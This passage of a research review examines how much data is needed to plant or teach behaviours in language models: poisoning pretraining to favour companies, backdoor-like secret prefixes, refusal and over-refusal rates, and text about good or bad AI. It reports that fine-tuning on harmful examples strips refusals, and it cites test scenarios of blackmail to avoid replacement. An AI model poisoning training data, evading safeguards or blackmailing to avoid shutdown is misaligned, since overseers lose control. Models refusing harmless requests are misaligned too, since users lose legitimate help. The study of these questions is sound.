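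In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter, and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens to favour one company over a rival. The pairs were Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair, they used 40 short questions with answers as poison and another 20 for testing. The score was the share of test questions on which the model preferred the answer favouring the chosen company to the same answer with the names swapped. Unpoisoned models scored between 52% and 55%.

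Larger models were trained on larger corpora, so some runs had about the same number of poisoned tokens even though the poisoned share of the corpus differed tenfold. The table compares these runs before post-training, using token counts calculated from the ratio of 40 tokens per parameter.

| Poisoned tokens | Smaller model | Rise in score | Larger model | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% | 9.5 points | 709 million parameters, 0.001% | 11.1 points |
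| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

In three of the four rows, the tenfold difference in share changed the effect only slightly. At a fixed share of 0.001%, by contrast, the rise grew from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. Both patterns suggest that the count mattered more than the share, even without a rare trigger. But the larger models may have learned more from each token, which would hide any dilution. Graf and colleagues did not vary the corpus at a fixed model size, so their runs cannot separate the two explanations.

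Neither study controlled the amount of contrary text. The web must contain many correct statements about the size of Texas, but probably few direct comparisons of Citroën and Renault on rough roads. A pair of company names is also a fairly rare context, so opinions comparing two companies may be closer to a backdoor than to a general disposition. The propaganda results would then fit c near zero. They are weak evidence about honesty, because situations involving honesty appear in almost any kind of text.

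The two studies also differ on how much of the poisoning's effect survives post-training. Graf and colleagues found that after SFT on clean data, the largest dose still raised the smallest model's score by 7.4 points, but the 1.3-billion-parameter model's by only 2.6. Zhang and colleagues still found a clear bias after post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The share of data they poisoned was no higher than the largest share Graf and colleagues used, although Zhang and colleagues' corpora were bigger.

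### Critical mixing ratios

Texts can compete without contradicting each other, because a model has limited room to store what it learns. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed biographies of invented people into educational web text. Each biography gave five facts, such as a birth date and an employer, in different wording each time it appeared. The web text did not contradict these facts, so c was effectively zero.

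A model of 70 million parameters trained with 320,000 biographies had near-zero accuracy on the facts when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training data. Its accuracy rose steadily only above 30%. A model of 410 million parameters, trained with 1.28 million biographies, had almost no accuracy when the share was 30%, but reached 80% accuracy when the share was 40%. Gu and colleagues call the share at which accuracy starts to rise quickly the critical mixing ratio.

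They then trained the smaller model for 16 times longer with the biographies at 20%. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but accuracy was still near zero. At shares above 40%, the number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly proportional to one divided by the share, so the number of appearances needed was roughly constant. Below that, the number of steps rose much faster, and the number of appearances was no longer a useful guide to learning. The researchers found a similar jump when they taught models to calculate the slope of a line, so the effect is not confined to memorized facts.

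Their explanation treats training as a packing problem, in which a model uses its limited capacity, M, where this reduces the average error most. Suppose that the error on web text falls with capacity as A/M^α. One more unit of capacity for web text then reduces the error by αA/M^(α+1). Using that unit for a fact saves an amount proportional to how often the fact appears. The model therefore learns the fact only if its frequency is above a threshold

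f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1).

In a test with biographies that appeared at different frequencies, the threshold was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.15, reasonably close to the theory's prediction of 1.28. In three families of open models, larger models also answered questions about more obscure subjects. Wikipedia page views served as a rough measure of how often a subject appears in training data.

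Under these conditions, a fixed share can look like a fixed count. With an exponent of 1.15, a model ten times larger has a threshold about 14 times lower. If its corpus is also ten times larger, the fact must appear about 30% fewer times, so the count stays nearly constant. If only the corpus grows, the fact must appear ten times as often. Experiments in which models and corpora grow together therefore cannot show whether the count or the share matters. When Souly and colleagues varied the corpus alone, little changed, probably because a single association uses so little of a model's capacity that capacity was not the limit.

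The biographies are a harsh test because each fact is arbitrary and learning it doesn't help with anything else. When biographies made up 20% of the training data, each one accounted for only about one token in 1.6 million. A rule such as "decline to help with weapons" applies to many documents, so it may justify the capacity it takes up much sooner. Thousands of separate safety rules, each with a few examples, would be more like the biographies.

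Repetition can then matter more than variety. When Gu and colleagues kept only half of the 1.28 million biographies and repeated them more often within the same share of the training data, the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy rose from near zero to 37%. When they kept 62.5%, each biography appeared less often than the threshold, and accuracy was again near zero. With real Wikipedia biographies, adding short restatements equal to 30% of the original text multiplied the number of facts learned by 20, at the same overall share. Two safety datasets with the same number of tokens could likewise differ widely in how often they present each point.

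### Safety behaviour tied to a secret prefix

A developer can also use a trigger to protect a model. *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. A customer can remove the model's refusals by uploading harmful examples. To prevent this, the company adds a few examples of refusals to the customer's data, each with a secret prefix of 150 random tokens. It later puts the same prefix in front of every request, so the model always sees requests in the context where it was trained to refuse.

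The team fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples and added 11 safety examples, one for each category of harm. The attack success rate (ASR) in this experiment is the share of harmful test questions that the model answered without a recognizable refusal.

| Training data | Prefix in test prompts | ASR of the fine-tuning attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no further training | No | 3.3% |
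| 100 harmful examples | No | 94.9% |
| The same, plus 11 ordinary refusals | No | 34.9% |
| The same, plus 11 ordinary refusals | Yes | 33.1% |
| The same, plus 11 refusals with the prefix | Yes | 3.6% |
| The same, plus 11 refusals with the prefix | No | 26.2% |

With the prefix, 11 refusals were enough to bring the model almost back to its original level, although the harmful examples outnumbered them nine to one. The prefix had almost no effect on a model that had not trained with it, so the benefit came from the learned connection between the prefix and refusing. Scores on tests of general ability stayed close to those of the model trained without the defence. In GPT-3.5-Turbo, the same method lowered the ASR from 75.6% to 14.9%, while ordinary refusals lowered it to 60.0%.

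A prefix of random tokens worked better than a meaningful one. In the Llama model, the attack success rate was 7.6% with a standard system prompt, the instruction that developers place before a conversation, and 7.3% with a prompt that GPT-4 wrote, about as long as the random one. Wang and colleagues suggest that random tokens are easier to learn as a trigger because they are so unlike other text. Longer random prefixes also worked better, up to about 150 tokens.

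The counting model correctly predicts the direction of the effect but not its size. Without a prefix, 11 refusals against 100 harmful answers make up 10% of the examples, yet the language model still refused about 65% of the test questions. It had already gone through safety training, so the refusal examples only had to preserve an existing behaviour. Refusals were also far from limited to prompts with the prefix. Test prompts without the prefix were the same kind that had come with harmful answers in training, but the model still refused about 74% of them.

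This shows some transfer beyond the trigger, but the ASR without the prefix was eight times the original model's. The 11 examples produced reliable refusals only in prompts that the company controlled, and a user who could run the model without the prefix would remove much of the protection. The experiment therefore does not support the idea that 11 examples could make a model safe in general. Wang and colleagues also leave open whether the method would work for a pretrained model that has not yet learned to refuse.

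## How much data refusal needs

Refusal lies between a backdoor and a broad disposition. As with a backdoor, the response is fairly uniform, but the trigger is the whole category of harmful requests, which users can word in many ways. A model also has to distinguish these from harmless requests that look similar, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, 11 refusals were enough because the model had already learned to refuse. Most of the studies below start from models that had not.

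### A few hundred refusals

In an early experiment, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, 2023) mixed harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, into ordinary fine-tuning data. A few hundred such pairs, or a few per cent of the data, made the models much safer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the finding as safe responses to about 95% of harmful requests when safety examples made up about 5% of the data. However, according to *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), over-refusal increased once the safety data exceeded about 2,000 examples.

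Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe on three newer base models, using 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 refusals. The two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, refused more than 90% of harmful requests, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion, refused over 75%. They also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones.

An even smaller dose can work for plainly worded requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 refusals from the dataset of Bianchi and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B then complied with 2% of the harmful requests in each of two test sets, and Mistral-7B with 1% or less. The similarity between 256 and the 250 poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues is a coincidence. Kim and Kim were not looking for the smallest number that works, and they added their examples in fine-tuning,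 where about 30 poisoned examples had been enough for a triggered jailbreak.

The training method can matter more than the number of examples. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three failed attempts to teach refusal by DPO to small Brazilian Portuguese models, one of them with about 28,400 preference pairs. In one attempt, the model learned to rate the refusal above the harmful answer in nearly every training pair, yet it refused none of 16 new harmful requests. SFT with 1,539 refusals, mixed with other examples, then raised the latest model's refusal rate on 218 harmful requests from 1–3% to 97%.

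### Harmless lookalikes

Over-refusal seems to come from the same generalization that lets models learn refusal from little data. Lu and colleagues tracked refusals during fine-tuning and found that the rates for harmful requests and for harmless requests that resemble them rose together. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even to describe how a hurricane forms temporarily reached about 10%.

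Their explanation starts from a single training step. When a step makes the model more likely to refuse a request x, it also affects another request x′, roughly in proportion to the similarity between the two:

change in log P(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how much the same parameter changes affect the model's output on both requests, and is built from inner products of their gradients. For a rare trigger and ordinary text, K should be close to zero, which is why clean text hardly disturbs a backdoor. Lu and colleagues found that K was high for harmful requests and lookalikes, and stayed high throughout fine-tuning. Ordinary refusal training therefore does little to separate the two kinds of request. The models could still distinguish most of them, since they refused harmful requests far more often than lookalikes.

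The team then added a stage before refusal training that used 500 harmful requests and 250 lookalikes, without answers, to push apart the model's internal representations of the two groups. This reduced over-refusal while largely preserving safety. The 250 lookalikes came from XSTest, one of the five over-refusal tests, so the results on the other four are better evidence.

The wording of the refusals matters too. Kim and Kim kept the same 256 harmful requests and changed only the answers. Most refusals in the original dataset combine a stock sentence, such as "I can't help with that", with a reason. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests of each kind. A partial or overcautious answer to a lookalike did not count as answering it.

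| Answers in the 256 safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

When the training refusals gave a specific reason instead of a stock sentence, the share of harmless lookalikes that the model failed to answer fell from about 60% to between 20% and 28%. The number of examples was the same, but the model gave slightly more harmful answers. A stock sentence fits any request that sounds dangerous, so the model can learn to produce it from surface cues like the word "shoot", whereas a reason that mentions counterfeiting only makes sense after a request about counterfeiting.

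### More data of the same kind

Li and colleagues provide the clearest test of whether a larger refusal dataset helps. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B that could follow instructions but had no safety training, and fine-tuned it on three large safety datasets and on random subsets of 2,400 examples from each. The two TRIDENT datasets contain only harmful requests. WildJailbreak also contains lookalikes with helpful answers, and many of its harmful requests are jailbreaks, in which the user disguises the request, for example as role-play. The last row is for the team's own dataset, Less is Safer, which is half harmful requests and half lookalikes.

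| Dataset | Examples | Harmful requests answered | Lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random subset | 2,400 | 2.3% | 52.1% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 2.0% | 49.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random subset | 2,400 | 3.1% | 47.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all | 26,000 | 2.5% | 50.7% |
| WildJailbreak, random subset | 2,400 | 17.7% | 36.8% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| Less is Safer | 2,400 | 4.4% | 27.7% |

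For the TRIDENT datasets, eight to eleven times more data changed the share of harmful requests answered by about half a percentage point. Over-refusal was already near 50% with 2,400 examples and hardly changed. WildJailbreak improved with size on both measures, but this took about a hundred times more data, and the result was still worse than Less is Safer's.

A separate experiment by the same team suggests that extra data helps much less after about 2,400 examples. When trained on 1,200 random examples from TRIDENT-Core, the model answered 8.0% of plain harmful requests and 24.3% of jailbreaks in one benchmark. Doubling the data to 2,400 examples lowered these rates to 3.3% and 10.0%, while using all 26,000 lowered them only to 2.2% and 8.3%. The 1,200-example result comes from a different comparison, so its training settings may not match exactly.

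Less is Safer did well partly because of how Li and colleagues chose its harmful requests. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret, such as one for financial fraud. They picked the requests that added the most new safety features per word. A second model rewrote harmless requests to sound dangerous until a safety filter flagged them, and a third checked that they were still harmless.

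The advantage of the Less is Safer data is a better balance between safety and over-refusal. A second base model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered 9.7% of harmful requests after training on it, compared with 5.1% after training on 2,400 random examples from TRIDENT-Edge. But it refused only 15.9% of harmless lookalikes, compared with 35.4% for the random examples. A developer who cared only about harmful requests would prefer the random examples.

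### The balance between refusals and helpful answers

Li and colleagues also trained the Llama model on 2,400 examples of either harmful requests or lookalikes alone, to see what each half of their dataset contributed. After training on harmful requests alone, the model answered 2.1% of harmful requests but refused 56.5% of lookalikes. After training on lookalikes alone, it refused 18.1% of lookalikes but answered 27.4% of harmful requests.

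Menezes and colleagues ran into the same problem by accident. They increased the number of harmful prompts behind their refusals from 50 to 465, which produced the 1,539 refusals, but left the amount of general data unchanged. Over-refusal nearly doubled, to 50%. From then on they kept the number of refusals at 1,539. They raised the number of general examples from 200 to 1,700, and over-refusal fell to 23.5%. The model still refused some people who asked how to help a friend in crisis, so they added more examples of helpful answers, including repeated ones about such crises. That reduced over-refusal to 11.8%.

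The team then ran a controlled version, keeping the 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers fixed while varying general data from 10% to 60% of the mix. The model refused all 16 harmful test requests until general data reached 40%, and 14 or 15 of them after that. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 11 of 34 at 10% general data to 2 at 50%, then rose to 4 at 60%. The fall is probably real, but with so few prompts and one run per mix, the rise could easily be chance.

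### Safety examples that make a model less safe

More refusal data can make models more dangerous when the examples are poor, though it did not in the results described so far. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, with 1% safety data (roughly 70 to 100 examples) mixed in. The attack success rate (ASR) here is the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, averaged over three benchmarks and all seven tasks.

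| Data added to the task | ASR, Llama3-8B | ASR, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% |
| 1% from BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% |
| 1% from BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% |
| 1% from Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% |
| 1% from Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% |

The same small dose of public safety data made the models much less safe when it came from BeaverTails and much safer when it came from Aegis. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues blame noisy examples in BeaverTails. Choosing the longest answers was also harmful, even with Aegis, where it raised the Llama model's attack success rate to 53.7%. This is probably because refusals tend to be short, so the longest answers include many that aren't refusals. As with a backdoor, about a hundred examples can evidently make a model refuse much more or much less.

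The team selected the requests on which the model most needed correcting. For each request, they used the model's internal activity to measure how strongly its own answer and the reference refusal each resembled a refusal, then kept the examples with the largest gaps. A simpler experiment supports this approach. The researchers split harmful requests into those that a model already refused and those that it answered, and paired all of them with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models tested, training on the requests the model had answered led to fewer unsafe answers than training on those it had refused.

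The study also varied the share of safety data during fine-tuning on a mathematics task. With Aegis, a few examples greatly reduced the attack success rate, but adding more sometimes raised it again. With random examples from BeaverTails, safety got worse as the share grew. In general, settings that made a model safer also made it refuse more harmless requests.

### Refusal data before post-training

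Developers can also add refusal data before post-training. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) adds refusals, safer rewrites of harmful web text and moral-education material to the pretraining data. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) midtrains base models on a smaller corpus.

The corpus began with about 185,000 prompts from public datasets. About 77% were ordinary requests and 23% were unsafe. A quarter of the unsafe ones were jailbreaks. For each prompt, the base model wrote a short document under seven fixed headings, including the goal of the request, relevant facts, possible consequences and the best way to respond. It also wrote out its reasoning, followed by an answer. Another model rejected poor attempts. A mathematics problem and a request for help stealing passwords went through the same steps, but only the second ended in a refusal. The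 finished corpus had about 367,000 records and 198 million tokens.

The ASR in this study is the share of harmful test requests, plain or disguised, that a model answers.

| Qwen3 base model | ASR before | ASR after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 30.4% | 8.4% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 34.1% | 6.6% | 81% |
| 8 billion | 25.4% | 4.9% | 81% |

Scores on tests of general ability also rose, from 47.6 to 73.1 in the 4-billion-parameter model. Much of the increase is probably because base models are bad at following instructions, and the corpus contained over 100,000 ordinary requests with answers.

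The 198 million tokens are not a measured minimum. Without the documents, the corpus had about 105 million tokens and worked about as well. After SFT, the 4-billion-parameter model's ASR, averaged over three SFT mixes, was 5.5% with the smaller corpus and 5.9% with the full one. The content of the reasoning mattered more. When Zhao and colleagues removed the reasoning about consequences, the same model's ASR on two of the benchmarks rose from 10.9% to 21.9%.

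### Varying the share of unsafe prompts

Zhao and colleagues next varied the share of unsafe prompts in a midtraining corpus of fixed size. They used the 4-billion-parameter model, with no SFT afterwards, and measured ASR on three benchmarks, over-refusal on XSTest and general ability on three tests.

| Unsafe share of prompts | ASR | Over-refusal | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 46.6% | 1.1% | 80.2 |
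| 25% | 8.5% | 9.7% | 81.6 |
| 50% | 9.0% | 19.4% | 79.9 |
| 75% | 4.7% | 34.9% | 79.8 |
| 100% | 0.0% | 88.0% | 45.0 |

They consider 25% unsafe prompts the best overall balance. Going from 25% to 50% doubled over-refusal and did not improve safety. At 75%, the model answered about half as many harmful requests, but it refused over a third of harmless ones. With only unsafe prompts, it never answered a harmful request, but it also refused nearly everything that sounded risky.

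The team tested no share of unsafe prompts between 0% and 25%. A quarter of the prompts is about 46,000, far more than the few hundred refusals that worked in fine-tuning. Most of the fall in ASR may well happen at a much smaller share, where over-refusal might also be lower. The sweep also can't separate the effect of adding unsafe prompts from that of removing ordinary ones, since one replaced the other.

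### A comparison with larger corpora

The team also compared its corpus with two larger ones. One was about 2.7 billion tokens of data from Safety Pretraining, and the other was 1.3 billion tokens about well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues made for midtraining. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, half of them about safety. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful requests.

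| Data added before SFT | Tokens | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.2% | 10.8% | 12.6% |
| Safety Pretraining | 2.7 billion | 12.4% | 7.7% | 5.0% |
| Tice and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 12.3% | 7.3% | 4.6% |
| Safety Mid-Training | 0.2 billion | 8.9% | 5.5% | 3.4% |

The smallest corpus gave the lowest attack success rate at every model size, even though it had only a fourteenth to a seventh as many tokens as the others. The gaps were modest, from 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points, but they widened when the SFT data contained no safety examples. At least for refusal, the content and format of the data can therefore matter more than the amount.

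Several differences between the runs make it hard to say by how much. The Safety Mid-Training models wrote their own SFT answers, while the models trained on the two larger corpora used answers from another model, one midtrained on the team's reasoning data. The models trained on the larger corpora also went through SFT in batches of 16 instead of 64. The corpora had different purposes, too. Tice and colleagues wrote about the general conduct of AI systems, whereas Zhao and colleagues both trained and tested on harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues kept test examples out of the training data and excluded two safety benchmarks that shared a source with it from the average, but their corpus was still much closer to the test. The comparison covers ASR and general ability but not over-refusal, so the safer models may also refuse more harmless requests.

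### How far refusal resembles a backdoor

Refusal of plain harmful requests behaves rather like a backdoor. A few hundred examples are enough, and more of the same kind add little. In the sweep by Menezes and colleagues, a fixed set of refusals worked almost as well when the amount of general data grew about thirteenfold. Over-refusal instead depended on how many helpful answers accompanied the refusals, so the number of refusals alone can't predict which borderline requests the model will refuse. The counting model would predict this, because helpful answers to harmless requests that resemble harmful ones are contrary text for refusal.

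Disguised requests are also harder to cover with a small amount of data. The Llama model that Kim and Kim trained on 256 ordinary refusals complied with 2% of plain harmful requests, but with an average of 21% across four harder benchmarks, some of which include jailbreaks. A model learning a backdoor has to learn only one trigger, but people keep finding new ways to disguise harmful requests.

A large dose does not necessarily solve this. Zhao and colleagues used their roughly 180,000 reasoning examples for SFT on the 4-billion-parameter model, instead of for midtraining. About 23,000 of the prompts came from WildJailbreak, and on new requests from that dataset the model's ASR was only 3.3%, compared with 73.3% after a standard SFT run. On JailbreakHub, a separate collection of disguised requests, its ASR was 44.8%, slightly worse than the standard run's 39.8%. The model had apparently learned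 to recognize one dataset's style of disguise. When the team used the same examples for midtraining instead, ASR rose to 28.7% on WildJailbreak but fell to 9.7% on JailbreakHub. Midtraining also trained the model to predict the prompts, while SFT covered only the answers, but the experiment does not show whether this explains the difference.

Li and colleagues suggest that a model can already recognize harmful content after pretraining, and that safety training mainly has to teach it where the boundary between harmful and harmless requests lies. That would explain why teaching plain refusals takes so few examples, and why the most useful examples are those close to the boundary, such as harmful requests that look innocent and innocent ones that look harmful.

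## Whether safety data generalizes across contexts

Zhao and colleagues' model learned to refuse the disguised requests in one dataset but still answered nearly half of those in another. The problem is larger for broad dispositions such as honesty. A developer can't write an example for every situation in which a model might lie, so most of the model's honesty has to come from generalization.

### Coverage and repetition

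Repetition strengthens a response in situations like those in the training data. Coverage means training on enough kinds of situation that a new one will usually resemble one of them. A backdoor needs little coverage because every prompt that should activate it contains the trigger. Lu and colleagues' K measures how strongly training on one request affects the response to another, and it is probably high between any two prompts that contain the trigger. K might be close to zero between a conversation about a medical error and an agent's report on files it has deleted, even though both call for honesty.

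A rough calculation shows how this affects the dose. Suppose that training on one kind of situation also teaches the model how to act in a fraction q of all situations, and that different kinds overlap only by chance. After training on m kinds, the fraction of situations still not covered is (1 − q)^m. To bring this down to 1%, a developer needs

m = ln 0.01 / ln(1 − q),

which is about 4.6/q when q is small. The last column of the table assumes that each kind takes 250 documents, the number that planted the gibberish backdoor.

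| Situations covered by one kind (q) | Kinds needed | Documents needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 250 |
| 10% | 44 | 11,000 |
| 1% | 459 | About 115,000 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | About 1.15 million |

This is only an illustration. Real situations don't fall into neat kinds, and the calculation ignores contrary text. But it shows that the dose for a disposition could range from hundreds of documents to millions, depending on how broadly the model generalizes from each one. Researchers can get indirect evidence about q by training a model on some situations and testing it on others.

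The result then depends on how much the test situations differ from the training data. The online essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* illustrates this with a network that learns to recognize forks. A familiar fork seen from a slightly new angle is hardly a new situation, and a new fork of similar design is only a little further from the training data. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, is much further away. The essay compares most tests of AI models to the new fork of similar design.

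A near test of an AI system's conduct might use new scenarios in the same format as the training scenarios. A more distant test might have the model work through a company's emails, where it has to notice an ethical problem that nobody has pointed out. If the model behaves less well on the distant test than on the near one, it has learned something narrower than a disposition from the data.

### Text about well-behaved AI

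Tice and colleagues pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, then midtrained them on another 50 billion. For one model, they added 5 billion tokens of synthetic text about well-behaved AI in pretraining and 500 million in midtraining. The text covered 2,671 scenarios, with an average of 2,815 documents about each, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and science fiction. The documents also explained why the AI had rejected the worse option.

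A second model got the same amount of text about AI systems that behave badly. The team filtered most text about AI out of a third model's training data. The table shows how often each base model picked the bad action in the two-option questions.

| Change to the training text | Bad choices, scenarios used to write documents | Bad choices, held-out scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
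| Text about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training on text about well-behaved AI reduced bad choices by 80% on the scenarios the text described and by 85% on those it didn't, so the model had evidently learned more than the right answers to the 2,671 dilemmas in that text. The team trained only one model of each type, but chance is unlikely to explain a reduction this large.

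However, the held-out questions were fairly close to the training data. The same AI model wrote both sets from material about AI safety, and every question offered two written options. The researchers had also included multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that their models would know the format.

Under the counting model, removing text about AI and adding good examples should both help, since the first takes away contrary text and the second outweighs it. In practice, adding good examples helped much more than removing text, and doing both worked about as well as adding good examples alone. Tice and colleagues point out that removing nearly all text about AI leaves a model with hardly any examples of an AI system facing a high-stakes choice.

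After SFT and DPO, when instructed to be a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the ordinary model still picked the bad action 34% of the time on the scenarios used to write documents, compared with 9% for the model whose training included text about well-behaved AI. The safety examples in post-training dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, while the test questions dealt with deception and power-seeking, so the result doesn't show whether the added text would still help after post-training aimed at the same risks.

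The team also tested whether the text about well-behaved AI had to be included from the start. They took a model that had finished midtraining and trained it on a final 1 billion tokens, half of them from this text and half replayed from midtraining. After post-training, this model picked the bad action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had the text throughout. About 500 million tokens of the text at the end worked nearly as well as roughly ten times as many spread over the whole run.

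This could mean most of the larger dose was unnecessary, or that text near the end of training has more effect per token. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers changed the amount and timing together. A run with 500 million tokens spread across all of pretraining would have helped separate them. In base models, text added late in training had a larger effect than text spread throughout, so timing is at least part of the explanation.

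### The same documents in a larger model

At OpenAI, Korbak and colleagues used some of the same documents to test generalization to more distant contexts. They started with a pretrained model about the size of the reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI (about 340 million tokens), a second on the same amount of text about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or strengthened the effect of the documents.

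The three models ranked in the expected order on the questions from Tice and colleagues. The gaps between them were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the held-out scenarios. All three also chose well much more often than the original study's models, which left less room for improvement.

The researchers then gave the models seven chat tests, including real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception and a scenario in which the model can blackmail someone to avoid being replaced. On five of the seven, training on text about good AI rather than bad AI made little difference. The model trained on text about good AI behaved better in the blackmail scenario, while the one trained on text about bad AI behaved better on a set of hard cases about human well-being. On all seven tests, both models did at least as well as the model given no extra text. In agentic tests,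 which gave models the chance to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding tasks, average scores did not differ significantly.

Korbak and colleagues suggest that both kinds of document make the model attend more to alignment as a topic, whatever the AI system in the story does, and that this might help it learn good behaviour faster during RL. They also say that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that fictional scenarios may be the wrong kind of text, and that documents might work better earlier in training. They add that the documents could be helping models recognize when they are being tested, in which case higher scores would not show that the models behave better.

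The dose of 340 million tokens was about two thirds of the 500 million that worked at the end of training in the original study's 6.9-billion-parameter model. If a fixed number of tokens were enough regardless of model and corpus size, 340 million should have had a clear effect, and on the nearest questions it did. A larger dose might strengthen that effect without extending it to agentic tasks, but Korbak and colleagues tried only one amount, so their results can't settle this.

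The two studies are also hard to compare directly because Tice and colleagues used SFT and DPO but no RL, mixed their documents with ordinary text, and had models too weak for agentic tests. Their results and OpenAI's are compatible if the documents mainly affect behaviour in situations like the ones the documents describe. OpenAI also found that behaviour on the chat tests, except blackmail, improved during RL even without safety training, and that this improvement mattered more than which documents the model had been trained on.

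### Values written into ordinary documents

Pretraining data includes far more kinds of situation than a set of invented AI scenarios, so adding safety text to ordinary documents could improve coverage. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tried this with short comments they call reflections. They wrote a constitution, a document that sets out the values an assistant should have. A separate model then read part of each selected pretraining document and wrote a first-person reflection on it in line with the constitution. The team inserted the reflection at a random point in the document, after a marker that signals the assistant's voice.

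They annotated about 51 million documents, or a tenth of a 500-billion-token corpus, split evenly by token count between harmful and harmless material. The reflections averaged only 53 tokens, so they totaled about 2.7 billion tokens, or 0.55% of the training mix. That is half as many tokens as Tice and colleagues used, but in nearly seven times as many documents.

To test timing, they trained 3-billion-parameter models on the same reflections either throughout pretraining or only in midtraining. All the models then went through supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations. The test least like the training data was a set of moral dilemmas from another benchmark, which the data did not target. In one dilemma, an AI system discovers fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug and can either report them or hide them so that patients keep getting the drug.

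On these dilemmas, the model with early reflections chose the risky option about 19 percentage points less often than the model with late ones. Late reflections were no better than none. In a smaller experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens, the advantage of early insertion was only about 4 points. On the hardest questions about the constitution, the advantage grew from about 7 points to 14.

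Minder and colleagues expect larger benefits at larger scales based on this growth. But the trend has only two points, and both the model and the corpus grew between them. If they annotated the same share of documents each time, the larger model's corpus also had about five times as many reflections. The results therefore can't separate the effects of more reflections, more ordinary text and a larger model. The researchers also measured choices by the probabilities the models assigned to written options, since small models often don't give a clear answer when they write freely.

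The advantage of early insertion seems to conflict with the good results Tice and colleagues got from late text. One possible explanation is that the tests differ in how closely they resemble the training text. Late documents about AI dilemmas may be enough to change answers to similar dilemmas, whereas values that apply to unfamiliar situations may need to develop alongside the rest of the model's knowledge. The jailbreak results give this explanation some support, because resistance to jailbreaks is closer to what the safety examples in SFT taught directly, and late reflections improved it at least as much as early ones.

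Even early reflections lost most of their benefit on the dilemmas when SFT used the original answers from public datasets instead of answers written in the same style and with the same values as the reflections. The model had learned values in comments on web pages, and post-training had to connect them to its role in chats. In another test, the researchers removed every SFT conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution. The model with early reflections still cited that article in chats, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model without reflections never did. Some of what the model learned in pretraining had therefore carried over to chats, but most of the citing depended on SFT examples.

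With the smaller models, the team also tried changing the reflections. Writing them in the third person removed nearly all of the benefit on questions about the constitution. Adding them only to harmful documents, or only to harmless ones, weakened both adherence to the constitution and resistance to jailbreaks. This fits the idea that coverage matters, although limiting the reflections to one kind of document may also have reduced their number.

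#### More safety conversations in post-training

Minder and colleagues then varied the share of safety conversations in SFT from 0% to 60%, keeping the total number of conversations the same. The jailbreak success rate fell sharply with the first safety examples, but only slightly beyond 5%, or about 15,000 conversations. Scores on the constitution and on the moral dilemmas hardly changed, and the models with early reflections stayed ahead throughout.

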